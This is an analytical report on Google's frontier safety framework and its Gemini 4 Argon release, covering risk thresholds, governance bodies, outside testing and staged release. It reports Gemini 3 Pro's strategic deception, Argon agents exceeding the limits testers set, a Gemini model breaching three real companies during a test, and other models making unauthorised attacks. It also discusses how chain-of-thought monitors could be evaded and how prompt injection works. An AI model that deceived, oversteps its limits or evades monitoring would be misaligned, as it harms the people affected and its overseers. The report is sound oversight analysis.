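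It is also hard to decide which model has reached the threshold. In the framework, Google says it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It uses this to argue against the most expensive security, since a thief who stole only the weights would get less of the benefit. But if Google is right, a threshold for a single model is hard to apply. Suppose Argon writes the code for an experiment, a smaller model checks it, and Google's own software schedules the runs. If research then goes 50% faster, no single model accounts for the speedup. Google also doesn't say whether "AI progress" means its own or the whole field's.

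Under the framework, an unspecified "appropriate governance function" would decide whether progress had accelerated. Google holds nearly all the relevant data, and the people best able to interpret them are the researchers whose work is being measured. A finding of substantial acceleration would require the company to meet level 3 security and make a safety case. These requirements give it a reason to set a high bar for "substantially", though it also has a commercial reason to advertise how much its models help its engineers.

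Google could reduce the room for dispute by choosing the measures and baseline years in advance, then publishing the results regularly. Outsiders would still have to trust the underlying records, but they could see whether Google had changed the standard.

### What the stealth finding triggers

Google also couldn't rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which concerns a model's ability to evade its overseers. In the related tests, recent Gemini models had improved more at understanding their situation than at acting unnoticed. In August, Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash hadn't reached the TCL.

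If Argon has reached the TCL, Google must review the model's misalignment risk periodically and find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it for high-risk work inside the company. Google can do this either by showing that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or by judging that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. A TCL doesn't require a safety case or a particular security level, and Google can continue developing the model in the meantime.

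The Argon report contains a holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its assumptions. Google has also built a platform for monitoring agents and responding to problems. These measures are much of what the TCL calls for, so Google seems to have acted as if Argon might have reached the TCL.

The finding also weakens an argument Google relied on for earlier models. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google DeepMind concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Google can't make that case with the same confidence for Argon, so it relies more on Argon behaving well and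 on catching bad behaviour in time.

For the second of these, Google monitors both the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Alerts go to a dedicated response team. Mowshowitz reports that Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and avoids training the model directly against the monitors. Such training might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as badly as before.

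Shah and Farquhar expect this kind of monitoring to work because a model can't get hard tasks right without writing out the steps, so its written reasoning should contain useful information. On easy tasks, the reasoning is often a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, because the model didn't need it. But a serious plan to undermine a company's research would probably be hard, and therefore visible to a monitor. Mowshowitz observes that Argon does worse on hard tasks when it evades such monitoring, which is consistent with this argument.

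The reasoning also has to be in language that people can follow. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google rated 99.98% of the reasoning it sampled as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. These figures are reassuring for ordinary use but are weaker evidence about the rare cases that matter most, since a clear explanation can still leave something out.

### The alignment assessment

Google's other new assessment examines what Argon tends to do, and part of it covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Overreach means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as changing a shared database when asked only to inspect it.

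These behaviors can waste a customer's time or damage their files, but they are also relevant to loss of control. A model that ignores small limits to finish a task might ignore more important ones when it has greater access. Google can accept the risk at the stealth TCL because a model is unlikely to have dangerous inclinations, so evidence about those inclinations could help Google decide whether to release the model.

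Google reports that Argon overreaches less than before, including by pushing ahead less often with tasks that can't be done. Mowshowitz concludes that Argon seems "relatively aligned on prosaic metrics", meaning everyday measures of good behaviour. In addition to training, Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the task if the model goes beyond what the user intended, according to BusinessToday.

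The size of any improvement is harder to judge because, according to Mowshowitz, Google chose different comparison models for different measures. Suppose the older Gemini 3.1 Pro overreached in 8% of tasks, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in 4%, and Argon in 5%. Argon would look much better than 3.1 Pro but slightly worse than 3.8 Flash. Both comparisons would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would think that Google's models were steadily improving and wouldn't know that Argon overreached more often than 3.8 Flash.

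Either model is a sensible baseline, since 3.1 Pro was the previous flagship and 3.8 Flash was more recent. Some tests may also have been too new for Google to have results for both. Mowshowitz still considers the pattern spin, and he found several cases besides the one on sycophancy. Google could answer the criticism by reporting both models' results wherever it has them.

Even a consistent comparison would show only that Argon behaves better than its predecessors in the situations Google tested. In late October 2026, agents based on Argon repeatedly exceeded the limits that outside testers had set for an impossible task, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. One test can't show how often this happens in normal use, and Argon may still overreach less than earlier models. But to argue that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations,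 Google needs evidence that the model overreaches rarely enough for the access Google gives it, including access to Google's own research.

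## Outside testers and government access

Some of the most unfavorable evidence about Gemini comes from outside Google, including the finding that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deceived people strategically. Outsiders with no stake in a launch may test for things that a company's own staff overlook. But they need Google's permission to use a model before its release, so Google decides who tests it, which version they get and how much the public learns about the results.

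### What Google has to do

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google may consider external evaluations "as appropriate" when it assesses a model, and may engage outside bodies, including governments, "where appropriate". Google could therefore release a frontier model that only its own employees had tested and still comply with the framework.

The framework also mentions involving outsiders where "required", a word Google had added by version 3.0. One such requirement comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google said in July 2025 it would sign. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown a model to be comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

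Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to that version matters because both outside evaluators and Google's own testers can mistake a model's refusals for a lack of ability.

Google sets a strict condition for warning governments about a dangerous model. It "aims" to share relevant information with them if it judges that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include test results and mitigation plans. The condition isn't met if Google thinks its safeguards are good enough, however capable the model is. A government that wants to examine such a model itself needs a separate arrangement.

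### Who has tested Gemini

Google has become more willing to name its testers. Its April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them, according to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

For Gemini 3, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more", and early access for the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind (2025) had named the same three evaluators in December. The institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

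| Model | Outside tester | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | UK AI Security Institute | Google doesn't say | Early access, for an unstated time |
| Gemini 3 | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others | Google doesn't say who tested what | For Gemini 3 Pro, a similar earlier version, for an unstated time |
| A Gemini model, May 2026 | Irregular | Cyber attacks | Used in Irregular's own test environments |
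| Gemini 4 Argon | UK AI Security Institute | Risks and safeguards | Tests under way in October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US government | Google's launch statement doesn't say | Voluntary pre-release process |

Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, and Dreadnode specialises in using AI for hacking. So Apollo probably ran the deception tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Dreadnode ran the cyber tests, but this is a guess.

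Google's Argon safety report has a general section on independent external testing, plus about a page on it in each of the chapters on CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation. The assessments of the stealth and AI research thresholds have no such heading, though Google may describe outside work on them elsewhere in the report. If outsiders tested these areas less than before, that would be a step backwards, because their earlier testing there found Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to deceive.

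Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the institute's scientists "are now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's agreements with developers provide for access before deployment, but Narayan's statement doesn't show when the institute received Argon or whether it finished any tests before Google gave the model to its first users.

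When Google introduced Argon, it said it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access while gradually letting more people use the model, The Indian Express reported. In that statement, Google didn't name the agency involved, describe the agency's tests, or say whether the government could ask for a delay.

Google also gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders and said they would get it without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. These defenders are using the model rather than evaluating it, but if Google can trust them with a less protected version, it should be able to find evaluators it can trust with one too.

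British access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. The Indian Express reported that the institute, in a letter published that month, said Anthropic had told it that only organisations in the US could use Mythos 5.1. Google wasn't among the companies named in the reports, and the institute did get access to Argon. But Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

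### How outside findings reach the public

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind chose outside testers for their expertise and experience and let them use their own methods. It compared the testers' findings with its own and took them into account when deciding whether the model had reached a CCL.

| Subject | What the outsiders did | How Google DeepMind responded |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological threats | Played attackers in set scenarios | Called the findings consistent with its own |
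| Radiological and nuclear threats | Ran a series of evaluations | Called them consistent |
| Cyber attacks | Set tasks loosely based on public classifications of attackers' methods | Called them consistent |
| Manipulation | Sent about 75,000 prompts and sorted the answers with their own classifier | Called them a "useful complement" |
| Sabotage of AI research | Tested whether the model could sabotage research on its successors | Agreed that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way on its own |
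| Deception and scheming | Gave the model chances to gain an advantage by deceiving people | Judged that severe harm was very unlikely |

In its report, Google DeepMind briefly summarizes each outside test but doesn't name the testers. It uses the phrase "third party evaluator(s)", so even the number of testers is unclear. Readers who doubt a summary therefore have no report from the testers themselves to compare it with.

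None of the summaries describes an open disagreement, but the one on deception comes close. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that the deception could affect users in rare situations when the model works as an agent, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model is weak at stealth. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the testers found that argument convincing.

It also applies the word "consistent" generously. On nuclear threats, for example, the two groups reached the same verdict but apparently for different reasons.

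Outside testers can publish more than this. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported under its own name that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anyone can read that finding without depending on OpenAI's account.

### The Irregular incident

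In May 2026, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cyber test run by Irregular, an AI security company. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, also built the 50 challenges in Google's first cyber benchmark.

The model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company. Irregular made two mistakes, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The fictional company's name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access they weren't supposed to have. The model could therefore reach real systems and had some reason to think they were part of the exercise. It guessed a password in one run and used login details it had found online in the other two. Google said the model did no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

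Google apparently didn't know about the incident for two months. Irregular told it at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google publicly confirmed the incident on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

Anthropic handled similar breaches in Irregular's tests much faster. After a disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found three cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it notified Irregular and the affected companies on Monday, 27 July, and published an account on Thursday, 30 July. Irregular may have learned of the problem from Anthropic, since it told the other affected companies at around the same time.

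Google said the behaviour wasn't misalignment, and that it didn't need to disclose the incident because the model's safety mechanisms had worked. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew about the incident and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. She added that the events showed "the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier.

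Google can reasonably argue that this wasn't misalignment, because the model pursued its assigned task against targets it took to be authorised and stopped when it learned they weren't. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, carried on after realising it had reached real companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

However, Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and three runs are too few to show that it would reliably stop. A model that stops half the time would stop in all three runs one time in eight. The published accounts also leave it unclear whether the model stopped on its own or a separate safeguard stopped it. If a safeguard did, the same model might carry on wherever that safeguard was missing.

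Google's reason for staying silent is less convincing. The main fault was in the test environment, and other developers and testers could learn from it however well the model behaved. Anthropic's disclosure had already made Irregular's problem public, so the delay did less harm, but Gemini users didn't know that Gemini had been involved. The framework doesn't cover this case, since Google aims to inform governments only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk.

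Government testers have had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute published an incident report about unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October, the institute described the security changes it had made and the work still to do. For Argon, Google said it isolates and seals test environments before high-risk training or evaluations begin. Outside testers who run their own environments have to take the same care, and Google has a strong interest in checking that they do.

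### How much a second team adds

An outside team is most useful when it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as Google. Suppose Google's staff and the outside team would each miss a certain dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If half of each team's mistakes have a shared cause, such as testing a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, both will miss it about 11% of the time. If all their mistakes are shared, both will miss it 20% of the time, as often as Google's staff would alone.

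Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro used their own methods, which makes shared mistakes less likely. But they tested an earlier version, as Google did for some of its own tests, so an error in Google's check of the final model would have affected both sets of results. Having one firm both build Google's internal cyber tests and test its models from outside carries a similar risk, because the firm may overlook the same model skills in both jobs.

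Testers who need a company's permission also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no public sign that any of them softened a finding about Gemini, and the deception result suggests they were willing to report bad news. A tester with statutory powers would not have to worry about losing access, but the British institute works under voluntary agreements.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking Google, as they did in late October when they gave Argon's agents an impossible task and watched the agents exceed their limits. But such tests come too late to affect the launch, and the testers usually have only the version with all its safeguards.

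Shah has proposed that outside auditors publish redacted findings, which would remove Google's control over what the public hears. Google could move towards this by letting testers publish their own summaries alongside its safety reports, and by stating which model version the testers had, how long they had it, and which safeguards were switched off.

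## What must be shown before a model is released

Test results show what a model could do without safeguards, but they don't determine whether Google can release it. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google sets conditions that depend on which threshold the model has reached and what the company wants to do with it.

| Assessment result | Release outside Google | Use inside Google | Further development |
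|---|---|---|---|
| No TCL or CCL reached | No further condition | No further condition | No further condition |
| CBRN TCL or any misuse CCL reached | Acceptable remaining risk and sufficient security; for a CCL, also a safety case | Sufficient security | Sufficient security |
| ML R&D CCL reached | Acceptable remaining risk, a safety case and sufficient security | Same as for release if the use is high-risk; otherwise sufficient security | Sufficient security |
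| Stealth TCL reached | Sufficient security, and either acceptable remaining risk or a model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations | Same as for release if the use is high-risk; otherwise sufficient security | Sufficient security |

"Sufficient security" means the level Google recommends for that threshold, or a lower level that it judges adequate. Google recommends no level for the two TCLs, so its judgement is the only standard for them. Wherever the table mentions remaining risk, a governance body must first accept that risk.

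The requirements increase most between the first row and the second. A model just below the cyber CCL needs nothing more under these rules, while one just above it needs tested safeguards, protected weights and a safety case. Google can add safeguards earlier, and has done so, but when a model is close to the threshold, what Google is obliged to do depends on a borderline judgment.

The requirements in the last column are much less demanding than those in the first. Google can keep training a model without misuse safeguards after it reaches a weapons CCL, because outsiders can't use the model yet. They could get access only by stealing the weights, so security is the only remaining condition.

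### How Google estimates the remaining risk

To assess residual risk, staff choose safeguards aimed at the dangerous ability, test them, improve them and estimate how much harm could still get through. For misuse, Google lists factors that the estimate could take into account:

- how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how hard it is to trick
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether the model could become more capable after the assessment
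- how many people will be able to use the model
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and how serious it was

In the earlier cyber example, 40 attempts a year with the model's help added $1.6 billion of expected harm. If safeguards kept the help from 95% of those attackers, the added harm would fall to $80 million. If Google also limited the release so that only one attacker in ten could get an account, the added harm would fall to $8 million. Google doesn't say how much added harm would be acceptable. It says mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

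Past misuse attempts are the weakest of these factors. Google reasons that safeguards needn't be as strong if the data suggest that few people attempt the misuse. But a new ability has no record of misuse, and few people may have tried with older models because those models weren't much help.

For the stealth and research thresholds, Google's list of factors includes the model's own inclinations but not other companies' models. That makes sense, since a model that might sabotage Google's research is just as dangerous to Google if a competitor has a similar one.

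A safety case adds an argument that reviewers can check. Without one, staff could list twenty favourable test results and conclude that the risk is acceptable, and a reviewer might not see which results the conclusion depended on. Suppose the 95% in the example came from tests in English only. A good safety case would state the assumption that the safeguards work equally well in other languages, so a reviewer could ask for evidence. Google must also send material updates to a safety case back for review, such as when an incident shows that an assumption was wrong.

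Google DeepMind has published a worked safety case as research. It uses tests of stealth and situational awareness to argue that a model couldn't scheme well enough to do severe harm, and it describes some ways the argument could fail. Like Google's reasoning about Gemini 3 Pro, this argument works only while the model does badly on the tests. Once a model reaches a CCL, the safety case has to rely on safeguards instead, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

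### Counting other companies' weaker safeguards

One of the factors is whether another company has a public model that has reached the same threshold and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google considers its own release "less likely to materially increase risk".

The argument for this is that an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. In the example, suppose 30 of the 40 attackers could already get the same help from another company's model. Google's release would then help only the other ten, and the added harm would fall from $80 million to $20 million. Withholding the model would prevent little harm and would deny hospitals and software companies a tool for defending themselves. The comparison doesn't affect whether the model has reached a CCL, so Google would still need safeguards and a safety case.

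The objection is that every developer could reason the same way. Suppose five companies release equally capable models one after another. An attacker tries each model once, and each company's safeguards fail 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Models released | Chance that at least one helps the attacker | Increase from the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
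| 3 | 49% | 13 points |
| 4 | 59% | 10 points |
| 5 | 67% | 8 points |

The fifth company can truthfully say that its release adds only 8 points to the attacker's chance of success, less than half as much as the first. Once all five models are out, every company can say the same, since withdrawing any one model would lower the total by only 8 points. Yet the five models together give the attacker a 67% chance. Halving the failure rate at all five companies would reduce that to 41%, while perfect safeguards at just one would reduce it only to 59%.

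In Google's detailed example, the other model's safeguards must be less effective than Google's, so a company with the weakest safeguards couldn't use the argument. But Google needs only one worse-protected model for its comparison. A model whose weights anyone can download would make the strongest comparison, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

The comparison is a fair way to estimate what one release adds, but a poor way to set a standard for safeguards. The framework doesn't set a minimum that is independent of competitors, or require Google to say publicly when it has relied on the comparison. Google could avoid most of the problem by adding both, and could still keep the comparison.

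### Security below the recommended level

Google can also accept security for the model's weights below the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the dangers.

There are good reasons for some flexibility. A thief who wants a certain ability will probably go after the least protected model that has it, so extra security on Google's model may achieve little. Strict controls also slow researchers who need the weights. And a fixed rule could stop development over one missing control even if another control dealt with the same threat. Google says its security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

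But the objection to the safeguards comparison is stronger for security, because Google only has to match the security of similar models. If every company followed this rule, all of them could stay below the recommended level indefinitely.

The comparison is also harder to check. Google can test another company's chatbot by trying to trick it, but it can't inspect that company's data centres to see who has access to the weights. Outsiders know even less about either company's security. Security is also the only condition in the table for further development, so if Google wrongly judges a low level adequate, no other condition would stop it from training a dangerous model further.

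### Which rule applied to Argon

Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber, CBRN and stealth thresholds, but the acceptance rules have no category for a model in that position.

On a literal reading, a model approaching a threshold hasn't reached it, so Google could release Argon without meeting any further condition. A more cautious reading is that Google should treat Argon as if it had reached all three thresholds, which would require one safety case covering cyber attacks and another covering biological weapons. Google did add mitigations, which fits the cautious reading but doesn't prove it, because the framework also allows mitigations before a model reaches a threshold.

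Google doesn't appear to have published a safety case for Argon. The chapters on misuse and loss of control in Google DeepMind's safety report have no section with that name, and the company doesn't promise in the framework to make safety cases public. It may have written one for its own reviewers.

The report does contain material that a safety case would use. About eight pages cover tests of the safeguards against misuse. The loss-of-control risk assessment takes up about eleven, including three on its key assumptions, so it looks more like a safety case than the misuse pages do. Yet Google was least likely to be required to make a safety case for loss of control, since the stealth threshold is only a TCL.

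### Fairwind and Argon's staged release

Google began restricting its cyber models before Argon. In July 2026 it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, and only inside CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing software flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI to Find and Fix Software* (2026), Google wanted to give defenders a head start while limiting misuse. A spokesperson said that keeping the model inside CodeMender made it easy to allow defensive work and block other cyber activity. Google had reason to be careful, because the model had written an attack that worked every time and got past two standard protections.

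In September, Google set up the Fairwind Program for the next model in the line, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence* reports that the program has more than 650 partners and is open to government agencies, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Partners must limit the tools to their own teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They must also have protections such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove who they are in more than one way. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives the same conditions.

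Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first gave Argon to a select group of vetted defenders. Google also gave its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Without those guardrails, safety depends much more on who the users are and how well they protect their accounts.

The number of partners therefore matters. If each had a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of an account to an attacker, the monthly chance of this happening to at least one partner would be 1% with ten partners and 48% with 650. Google hasn't said how many partners received Argon, so it's hard to judge whether this was the kind of small private release that the framework treats as low-risk.

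TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program* objects that Google alone chooses who gets the tools, with no public criteria and no appeal. Hospitals, small towns and medium-sized companies outside the programme have to use older tools, and an attack on one of them can spread to its customers and suppliers. The article accepts that limiting the number of users reduces the risk of abuse. Publishing the criteria would answer part of the criticism without admitting anyone new.

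Before releasing the model more widely, Google wanted to strengthen its protections against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which the model runs, according to Hindustan Times. Digital Trends reported that the wider release would come only after testing with US government agencies and a small group of trusted partners. The general release came 13 days after the announcement. Willison (2026) reported that the model was available through Google's API and to customers on a $100-a-month plan.

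Thirteen days is a short head start. Google says its cyber tools can cut the time to repair a flaw from weeks to minutes, but hospitals still have to install the repair, and some will take much longer than two weeks. The delay was probably more useful for giving Google time to adjust its guardrails using feedback from early testers.

Google reversed the order for a later model, Gemini 4 Neon. Subscribers and programmers got it on the day it was announced, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The Free Press Journal reported that its cyber version was due to reach Fairwind defenders in the following days. Google said Neon had the same level of protection against severe misuse as Gemini 4 Carbon, released shortly before it. If so, Google was relying on the public version's guardrails instead of giving defenders a head start.

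### The tests of Argon's safeguards

Google DeepMind tested Argon's misuse safeguards for coverage and adversarial robustness. Coverage is whether the safeguards catch the full range of harmful requests, and Google tested it for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Adversarial robustness is whether the safeguards still work against a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. Google tested this for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm.

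A safeguard can do well at covering different kinds of attack and badly at resisting disguised requests, or the reverse. A filter might block every plainly worded request for malicious software but miss the same request disguised as a school exercise. Another might catch cleverly disguised requests but have no rule for some kinds of attack.

Repeated attempts matter here as they do in the cyber tests. An attacker whose jailbreaks work 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If Google closes his account after ten, his chance falls to about 10%, unless he can easily open another. This is why Google combines several kinds of protection. Mowshowitz lists safety training, classifiers that check requests and answers, probes, monitors of the model's written reasoning, and action against accounts after release. He wanted more detail, but Google keeps its description vague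 to protect trade secrets.

Help Net Security reported that internal and external red teams tested the strengthened safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. Google says in Argon's model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That wording does not indicate how often the attacks succeeded, and Mowshowitz did not find it reassuring.

Google also reports that Argon resisted prompt injection "in most test scenarios" and did significantly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all of those tests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user. This is a serious danger when an agent has access to someone's files. But the result is little evidence of how well Argon resists jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

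*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of eight release documents from four AI companies, finds the documentation stronger when an outsider can trace the connection from a model's ability to the threshold, the mitigations, the remaining risk and the decision to release. For Argon, Google names the thresholds it couldn't rule out and describes the kinds of safeguards it added. It doesn't say in its public summaries how much risk it thought remained or why it found that acceptable.

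## The review councils and the launch decision

Once a model reaches one of Google's thresholds, somebody senior has to accept the remaining risk before the company can release it. Google has publicly named five bodies that review its AI work at a high level. It says one of them, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases, but it doesn't say which of the five accepts the risk.

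### The five bodies

| Body | Known members | Job | Known power | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Reviews projects against Google's AI Principles | Could approve plans after an alert, under version 2.0 | April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council (ASC) | Shane Legg, who leads it | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures | Same, and reviewed how Google applied the framework | April 2025 |
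| Google Trust & Compliance Council | None | Google doesn't describe it in the framework | Could approve plans after an alert, under version 2.0 | February 2025 |
| Launch Review forum | None | Reviews model launches | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, without names | Advises on the long-term effects of AGI | None beyond advice | February 2026 |

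The RSC and the ASC work closely together. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the RSC as the company's internal review group. At that time Ibrahim was Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and King was its senior director of responsibility. The two councils check research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. They also advise and work with the research and product teams behind the most important projects, so a team may get help from the same people who later review its work.

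The AI Principles set a different test from the framework's. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), a core principle is to pursue AI work whose likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A model that helps thousands of hospitals and a few criminals might pass that test easily but still need a safety case under the framework because of what the criminals could do with it.

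Google mentions the Launch Review forum in a short passage of its February 2026 progress report. The forum covers models, while other reviews cover the products Google builds on them. In the same passage, Google introduces the AGI Futures Council, which advises Alphabet's board and management. Its topics include technical safety, sharing the benefits of AGI widely, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. The council might discuss whether Google should build a certain kind of system at all, but nothing public suggests that it votes on launches.

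Google doesn't mention the RSC, the ASC or the Trust & Compliance Council in that passage. They may no longer have a role in launches, or Google may have left them out of the description.

The names in the table may also be out of date. King was still working on the framework in September 2025, when Flynn, King and colleagues announced version 3.0, but the company's leadership has changed since then. Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's August 2026 post about Hassabis's move, that the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. The AGI Futures Council would suit that role, but Google hasn't said whether he sits on it. Nolan describes the move as a step away from day-to-day management, so Hassabis is probably less involved in individual launches than he was.

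### How Google took the names out of the framework

In version 2.0, Google wrote that when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. It gave the ASC, the RSC and the Trust & Compliance Council as examples, joined by "and/or", so approval by any one of them might have been enough. It also said the ASC would periodically review how Google was implementing the framework.

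The leaders of two of these councils had helped produce the policy. Google lists King among the leaders of the work on version 2.0 and credits Ibrahim and Legg with substantial contributions. They would have understood the rules well, but they were judging the results of a system they had helped design.

This power covered plans for dealing with an alert, not launches. Before the general release of a model that had reached a CCL, an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate. Google hasn't named that body, which had the final say, in any version published since February 2025, even version 2.0. Dropping the names after version 2.0 therefore removed some information, but less than it first appears.

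Google dropped the governance section from version 3.0, including the requirement that somebody approve a response plan. The safety case now went to "the appropriate governance function", a broader term than "body" because it could mean a department, a procedure or one official as well as a group of people.

In version 3.1, Google added a one-paragraph governance section. It describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. Google doesn't name any body or position there, and Google DeepMind named none on its public frontier safety page in July 2026.

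The missing approval requirement matters more than the missing names, because under version 3.1 a response plan may raise the alert threshold that a model has just crossed. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the plan, so at least one group outside the testing team would have seen such a change. Version 3.1 has no such requirement, although Google may still have one internally.

Google now promises to assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, or sooner if it has reason to think that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The yearly deadline is better than the earlier, vaguer "periodically". Unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result, but Google doesn't promise to publish it.

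The GovAI reviewer also noticed that Google published *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* without a press release, unlike earlier editions, and that the text refers to "Google" where earlier editions referred to "Google DeepMind". Google did update the web post about version 3.0 on the same day. Google hasn't said why Google DeepMind's own councils are no longer in the document, but it might be because responsibility has moved up to the parent company.

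### From a test result to a decision

Google has never published a full account of how a worrying result reaches the people who decide on a launch. The table combines what the company and its staff have said at different times. "Documented" means that Google or a member of its staff has described the step, which doesn't prove that it happened for a particular model.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
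| Testers run the evaluations, and experts judge the model against the thresholds | Documented | Framework and the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| After an alert, staff write a response plan | Documented | Version 3.1 |
| A governance body approves the plan | Documented for version 2.0, unknown since | Version 2.0 |
| Staff assess the remaining risk and, at a CCL, write a safety case | Documented as a rule | Version 3.1 |
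| Executives consider the results, safeguards and risks | Documented in general terms | Progress report of 2025 |
| A governance function accepts the remaining risk | Documented as a rule, but its identity is unknown | Version 3.1 |
| The Launch Review forum approves the release | Documented | Progress report of 2026 |
| The forum is the governance function that accepts the risk | Inferred | Both decide before a release |
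| Pichai settles a dispute between the safety team and those who want to launch | Documented | Shah's interview of December 2025 |
| The AGI Futures Council or Alphabet's board hears about the model | Unknown | – |

The phrase "required launch thresholds" in Argon's model card suggests that someone had set pass marks for the safeguards and that the launch reviewers could see whether Argon had met them. Google hasn't said who set the pass marks, what they were, or whether the reviewers could have refused a model that met them.

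The gap is different for earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the CBRN alert while version 2.0 of the framework was in force, so one or more governance bodies should have approved a plan for each. Gemini 3 Pro triggered the cyber alert under version 3.0, which did not require this approval.

Some models also need approval for high-risk use inside Google, but it is harder to trace who gives that approval than who approves a release. Google describes the Launch Review forum as reviewing launches, so it may have no part in approving internal use. No other body in the table is clearly responsible for it.

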